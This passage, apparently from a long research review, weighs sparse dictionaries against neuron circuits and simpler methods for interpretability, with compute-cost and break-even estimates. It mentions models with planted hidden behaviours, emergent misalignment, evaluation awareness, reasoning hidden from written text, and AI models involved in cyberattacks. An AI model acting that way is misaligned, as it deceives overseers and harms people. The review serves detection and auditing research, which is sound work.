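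About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, roughly the same as with SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because the alternative was the MLP's final output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a slight advantage when the researchers chose components with an older gradient method, but relevance patching removed it. This may explain why Jafari and colleagues found neurons so much less efficient than SAE features in a very small model.

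Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in Llama. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's first choice of answer in ways that fitted the groups' descriptions. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

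This is good evidence that the best-known example of circuit tracing doesn't require a transcoder. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and selecting 23 neurons from 257 involved as much judgement as grouping features does. The measured comparison was with SAEs rather than transcoders, and it used short sentences built from four templates. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

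### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire trained the SAE used in several of the audits described earlier. Its *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a much broader claim, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous piece of that evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped find some of the evidence, but now thinks such neurons usually have related roles that grew out of one another. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

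In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, that another 7 per cent have two related roles, and that researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. If this is right, training a second model to separate the neurons' roles is mostly unnecessary. But the essay presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations are included.

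*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on MIT Technology Review, cites two researchers who were unconvinced by the post. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's objection applies equally to transcoders, so it is no reason to prefer them. A model with understandable neurons can still be far too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole.

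Goodfire published more evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a language model given a description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

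A harder test removed a neuron and substituted activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least for strong activations. This result is better evidence than the 95 per cent, because someone who knows a neuron's subject can easily rule out random text.

None of these results compares neurons with a transcoder, and the first is less impressive when that comparison is made. In a model with 400,000 neurons, the remaining 7.8 per cent would be about 31,000 neurons per token, while Haiku's largest transcoder had an average of 235 active features. Arora and colleagues showed that an attribution method can narrow down the neurons for a particular answer, but it has to start with many more candidates than it would with a transcoder.

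testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but draws attention to the prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, including in situations unlike the training data. Good descriptions on ordinary text may not be enough for that. Transcoders have shown the same weakness, as with the scrambled request for malware.

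### From neurons to safety tasks

Two articles from Anthropic's fellows programme make this work more relevant to safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron adds to the model's activation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and makes "John" more likely in both cases. Its automatic description doesn't mention the name. Using the Jacobian lens to read such outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

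*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on some of the tasks where SAEs had given disappointing results. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including models with emergent misalignment.

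The detection result resembles DeepMind's 2025 finding that a trained probe beat SAE features at recognising harmful requests. Labelled data still gives probes an advantage over neurons, but neurons can be used without training a dictionary.

### What a transcoder still offers

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with neurons. Both substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures, including reconstruction and how easily a language model could interpret the units. The researchers concluded that the clearer, simpler graphs justified the effort of training a transcoder.

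Arora and colleagues object that this comparison was unfair to neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had kept the neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. A neuron can be strongly active without affecting the answer, and a less active one may matter more. A fairer test would keep all the neurons in the calculation and use the attribution method to choose among them. Arora and colleagues used attribution this way but compared neurons with SAEs, so neither study directly compares neurons with a cross-layer transcoder under the same method.

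The strongest argument for transcoders is still that they can merge repeated steps. If a model keeps a concept active through ten layers, a graph of neurons will contain at least one neuron for each layer, whereas a single cross-layer feature can represent them all. Someone using neurons has to group them afterwards. Arora and colleagues describe this grouping as an unsolved problem in their 2026 paper, though they have since automated much of it in a follow-up.

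But merging can also make a transcoder hide steps that the model takes. Neurons are part of the model, so a graph built from them has no reconstruction errors. Researchers can also build neuron graphs throughout a model's training without updating a dictionary. Frozen attention is a problem for both kinds of graph, since Arora and colleagues also hold the attention patterns fixed when they calculate the edges.

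The disagreement is partly about convenience. Even in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues expected that graphs made with raw neurons would "yield plenty of interesting insights". For a model without a transcoder, neurons are now a reasonable place to start. Where a public transcoder exists, a researcher can trace the same prompt with both neurons and the transcoder, then test the explanations that differ between the two graphs.

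## What the dictionaries cost and whether the uses repay it

A researcher with a suitable public transcoder can start tracing at once, but only because somebody else paid to train it. The same is true of the SAEs in many of the earlier cases. Whether the expense was worthwhile depends on how often researchers use a dictionary to find something they would have missed with a cheaper method.

### The record so far

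The table gives the main result of each case and the strongest simpler method that researchers tried on a similar problem.

| Task | What the dictionary found | Strongest simpler method | Which did better | Did the searcher know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Features that together detect most of them | Linear probe | Probe | Yes |
| Finding flaws in labelled data | Full stops that gave away ChatGPT's texts | Linear probe run over other text | Equal | No |
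| Explaining labels on texts | Surprise and other traits linked to clicks | Language-model agents that test hypotheses | Agents on accuracy, SAE probably on cost | No |
| Explaining raters' choices | LMArena voters punish refusals | Prompting a language model and clustering its output | Both found it | No |
| Searching Tulu 3's training data | A stray phrase and the prompts that trigger it | Language model reading in batches | SAE | No |
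| AuditBench | A few useful leads, such as AI regulation | Scaffolded text completion | Text completion | No |
| Guessing a secret about the user | The user's gender | Having the model write as the user | Writing as the user | Knew the kind of secret |
| *Pando* | Nothing that helped | Relevance patching | Relevance patching | Had a list of ten candidates |
| Predicting the effect of prompt edits | Nothing that helped | Reading the exchange | Equal, or reading alone | Yes |
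| Explaining emergent misalignment | The toxic persona | Mean-difference steering vector | Similar control, but only the SAE gave labels | Knew the behaviour, not the cause |
| Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | Growing features for fake content | Steering vector from one pair of prompts | Equal at suppressing it | Partly |
| Finding narrow fine-tuning | The planted change in all ten models | Average difference in activations | Roughly equal | No |
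| Tracing the capital of Texas | The intermediate step, Texas | Circuits made of neurons | Equal on this example | Yes, for the neurons |

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are good at discovering concepts and poor at acting on known ones. The second claim is well supported, since a dictionary did not do best in any of these cases when the searcher already knew the target. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a study by Nguyen and colleagues that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions. SAEs seemed better there for building classifiers of personal information, although the SAE did worse on English text.

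Dictionaries have a mixed record when the searcher doesn't know the target. They clearly won only on Tulu 3's training data. They also gave a more reliable list of raters' preferences than one language-model method, but came far behind on AuditBench. Dictionaries seem to win only when the searcher doesn't know what to look for, but even then they don't always win.

The successes also tend to involve a large collection of texts and a pattern that is rare or hard to describe in advance. Researchers used the dictionary to describe the texts here, so it hardly mattered whether its features matched any particular model's inner workings. The best results from studying models' internals are the toxic persona and the growth of features for fake content. Both gave researchers something specific to investigate, but a simple steering vector then controlled the behaviour about as well as the dictionary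 features did.

In some of the ties, the simpler method looks better than it is, because the researchers already knew from a dictionary what to look for. The discoveries probably also overstate how useful dictionaries are, because a search that finds nothing rarely becomes a paper. On AuditBench, *Pando* and the test of prompt edits, the researchers set the tasks without knowing what the dictionary would find, and the dictionary did not beat the best alternative on any of them.

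### Compute, storage and labels

The best public figures on the resources used to build dictionaries come from DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Training them took more than 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

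The activations take up so much storage because each token produces a long vector at every place the team studied. For one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each token takes up 14 kilobytes, so 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. Even so, the team calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

Training Gemma Scope took about a fifth of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²². If an A100 chip performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would have taken about 140,000 chip-hours and cost about $280,000, excluding storage and staff.

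A single dictionary is much cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 features processes a batch in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, which take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. This excludes the compute needed to run Gemma to produce the activations. Academic researchers often use less compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 74,000 to 131,000 features on 500 million tokens, and each took about 12 hours on one A100, or about $24 at the assumed price.

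The resources a dictionary needs rise quickly when it spans several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds transcoders and crosscoders. Features in a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to later layers, so a 26-layer model has 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 pairs of layers to connect, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. The team used specialised code to keep the compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the whole release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

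A dictionary for a new model doesn't always have to be trained from scratch. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base-model SAEs for the chat models, and started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Someone auditing a fine-tuned Gemma could also adapt existing SAEs. Not every investigation needs a full set. For finding features connected to a behavioural trait, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs from a subset of layers, and says that those with about 262,000 features and medium sparsity should suit most people. The main reason to cover every layer is to trace circuits.

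Labelling the features is a separate expense. If a language model needs 3,000 tokens of examples to label a feature, at $0.50 per million tokens, labelling 131,000 features would cost about $200, several times as much as training the small dictionary. Labelling all 30 million in Gemma Scope would cost $45,000. Checking the labels would add to this. A researcher can avoid most of the expense by labelling only the features that turn up in an analysis, as HypotheSAEs does, but can't search the dictionary by topic beforehand.

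The largest cost is probably researchers' time, so any over-investment by the field was mostly there. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering neural networks. If each costs $300,000 a year and a third of their time goes to sparse dictionaries, the total is $10–20 million a year, or 35 to 70 times the estimated compute cost of Gemma Scope.

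### When a dictionary breaks even

Let C be the up-front cost of a dictionary and s the amount it saves on each investigation compared with the best alternative. It breaks even after

n = C / s

investigations. Jiang and colleagues' token counts give one estimate of s. Comparing a model's responses with those of nine others took about 8.4 million tokens with a language model and 0.4 million with an SAE that had already processed the responses. At $0.50 per million tokens for both, the SAE saves $4. A dictionary might instead save a researcher four hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, s would be $400.

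The cost C depends on what already exists. With a public SAE, the only up-front cost is processing the responses once, which took 2.4 million tokens and cost $1.20. A small new dictionary might cost about $1,800 in total: $24 for chips, $200 for labels and $1,600 for two days of a researcher's time. The last row of the table uses the $280,000 estimate for all of Gemma Scope.

| Starting point | C | n if each use saves $4 | n if each use saves $400 |
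|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable public dictionary | $1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| A small new dictionary | $1,800 | 450 | 5 |
| A full set for a family of models | $280,000 | 70,000 | 700 |

All the prices are assumptions, and a dictionary for a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B would cost more than the small one here. But the differences between the rows are so large that moderate errors in the prices wouldn't change the conclusion. Training a dictionary to save tokens on a few comparisons makes no sense, but using a public one can save money immediately.

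Many people can share the cost of a public set. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2, and several studies in the first table also used public dictionaries. Seven hundred uses across the field is a reasonable number. The condition that each use must save something is harder to meet. On AuditBench and *Pando*, other methods gave better results, so s was zero or negative and no number of uses would have repaid the cost.

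The formula also leaves out findings that no cheaper method would produce. Suppose that one investigation in 100 reveals a problem worth $50,000 that every other method would have missed. The average value per investigation is then $500, and the full set breaks even after 560 investigations. This is the best financial argument for dictionaries, but the published cases can't establish how likely such a finding is, because few of them show that a strong alternative would have missed the discovery.

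Sometimes the alternative is a better dataset. Marks expects interpretability to matter most where a suitable dataset is missing, but another researcher doubted that suitable datasets would often be missing if people put as much effort into making them as into interpretability. When one is missing, interpretability saves the cost of making it, which could be large. But that saving is probably shrinking, because language models can now write many kinds of examples cheaply.

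### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can take little compute to use and still describe the model poorly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations and by fixing parts of real SAEs at random values.

The artificial test used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Every SAE had exactly 3,200 features and was set to use about 20 at a time, matching the true numbers, which nobody knows for a real model. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in one activation in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered between 7 and 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The 9 per cent figure therefore does not apply to SAEs in general.

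Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were common ones. This makes sense, because a concept that appears once in 300,000 activations has very little effect on average reconstruction error. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, while the other three designs recovered almost none.

The test may be harder than a real model because it had so few dimensions for its number of concepts. By a common estimate, telling which k of n concepts are active takes k × ln(n/k) dimensions. For 20 active concepts out of 3,200, that is about 101, and the test had 100. A typical language model probably has more than it needs. But a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the result, since TopK succeeded with the same number when the concepts were equally common.

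Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained the rest. The second let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third froze the encoder's directions, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned real concepts, these versions should score much worse on them.

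| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Versions with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already reported the related problem that automatic interpretability scores don't distinguish a trained model from a random one.

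These results are strong evidence against using such scores to show that a dictionary is faithful, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the handicapped versions still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. Training can therefore give it a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept, while two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of a few hundredths. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope, and suspect that their ordinary SAEs had stayed close to their starting points. Longer training might widen the gap between the ordinary and handicapped versions.

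How much this matters depends on the use. Someone proposing hypotheses about labelled text can largely ignore it, because the test on held-out texts uses only the names. The SAE's training does seem to help there, since Movva and colleagues found that an SAE produced about four times as many usable names as principal components did. People searching training data can rely on what a dictionary finds once they have read the examples, but an empty result doesn't prove that the data is clean.

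The bias towards common concepts is more serious for audits, because a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may involve concepts that the dictionary never learned. Auditors can still follow up a suspicious feature, but they can conclude little from not finding one. Explanations of misbehaviour and comparisons between models are more reliable when researchers steer with a feature and see the expected change, preferably with random features as a control. Attribution graphs depend most on the dictionary's accuracy, because they describe a sequence of steps and a mistaken direction can distort several of them.

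### Did the field over-invest?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind argued that SAEs had some good uses but no longer justified so much of the field's effort. They thought the large investment had made most sense while SAEs might transform every other part of interpretability, which now seemed unlikely. They also argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases in which they beat simpler methods.

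By December the team was also criticising its own methods. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nobody knew how much accuracy a useful dictionary needed, so improvements taught the team little. Tests on practical tasks were far more informative, which suggests that the field could have reached the same conclusion sooner and with less work.

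Marks agrees that some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of SAEs, but thinks much of it applies more widely. When a simpler method matches an SAE, the result may be weaker evidence for SAEs in particular, or it may show that fewer problems need interpretability at all. Marks interprets the success of semantic search in the auditing game almost entirely in the second way. When a linear probe finds a dataset flaw that an SAE also found, the credit mostly moves from SAEs to another form of interpretability.

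In the first table, scaffolded text completion, language-model agents and having the model write as the user don't use the model's internals, so their successes count against interpretability in general on those tasks. Relevance patching, steering vectors and neuron circuits do use them, so their successes count against dictionaries specifically. Dictionaries often lose to both kinds of method, so someone who gives up on them because of this record should also have doubts about some of the more ambitious alternatives.

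Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote both Gemma Scope and DeepMind's negative results, offered a more modest view of SAEs in the same discussion. Rajamanoharan regards them as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, closer to clustering than to a method that finds the model's "true representational directions". Analysts use clustering without believing the clusters are the only correct way to divide the data. On this view, the random-baseline results are much less troubling, because a cluster can lead an analyst to a good hypothesis even if it doesn't match anything the model uses.

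Clustering usually takes much less compute than training an SAE. Rajamanoharan was unsure whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that don't need much compute up front, or methods that don't need access to the model's internals. Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers who no longer expect to find the true features might accept somewhat worse dictionaries if training them took much less compute. The small gap between ordinary and partly random SAEs gives some reason to think this could work.

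The best defence of the investment is that it produced ideas and tools that have lasted longer than the original plan. Natural language autoencoders use the SAE's basic scheme, and researchers use SAE features to check the descriptions these autoencoders produce. Work on neuron circuits takes its examples and many of its questions from circuit tracing. Rajamanoharan singled out circuit tracing's methods for pruning large graphs and its better software as valuable in themselves. Researchers can also use dictionaries to help explain directions found by other means, as Arditi and Chen did with the change in misaligned models.

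It is hard to say how much of this needed dictionaries. Gradient attribution and steering vectors don't need them, and researchers could have built neuron circuits earlier if they had believed that neurons were readable. If Cammarata is right that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, it put a lot of effort into a detour. But the choice looked reasonable in 2023. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's study of a small model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that researchers at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by their most generous measure. The more optimistic estimates of 2026 come from newer models and better tools.

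Others object to judging research by such comparisons at all. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with black-box methods despite having overheads that they don't. The work that wins the comparison survives, but it may not be the work that produces the most understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's strategy made a similar point about basic science, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories.

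For someone choosing an audit tool, the overhead matters and the comparison is fair. The objection is more persuasive for research meant to explain how models work, where a good explanation may take years to become useful. DeepMind's team accepts that part of the field should do such work, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. Wanting to understand models is also not a reason to use dictionaries in particular. Their supporters would still have to show that the features are real enough to build a theory on, and the random baselines make that harder.

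### How two laboratories changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team recommends that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the larger problem, then try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It would use SAEs to discover unexpected things, but recommends making a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. It expects the same lessons to apply to transcoders and crosscoders.

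Less than three weeks later, the company released Gemma Scope 2. The break-even calculation explains the release despite so much criticism, because once a laboratory has paid for the dictionaries, outside researchers can use them for almost nothing. Under the new strategy, anyone with trained cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. McDougall and colleagues hoped people would use the release for circuit analysis, debugging strange behaviour and comparisons with simple baselines, and were less excited about new SAE designs.

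Anthropic described a similar move a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

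Anthropic's reasons differ from DeepMind's. DeepMind was reacting largely to the success of simple methods, while Anthropic expects some of those methods to get worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Anthropic's models have also been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

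This could change the results in the first table, where many of the winning methods relied on evidence in the model's text. Rajamanoharan gave the same reason in 2025 for continuing interpretability research even though black-box methods could already answer many questions. But a greater need for white-box tools doesn't necessarily make dictionaries more necessary. Anthropic's fellows were still developing SAEs in June 2026, and Anthropic called SAEs "a valuable tool". However, it can now also use linear probes, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens to monitor and investigate its models.
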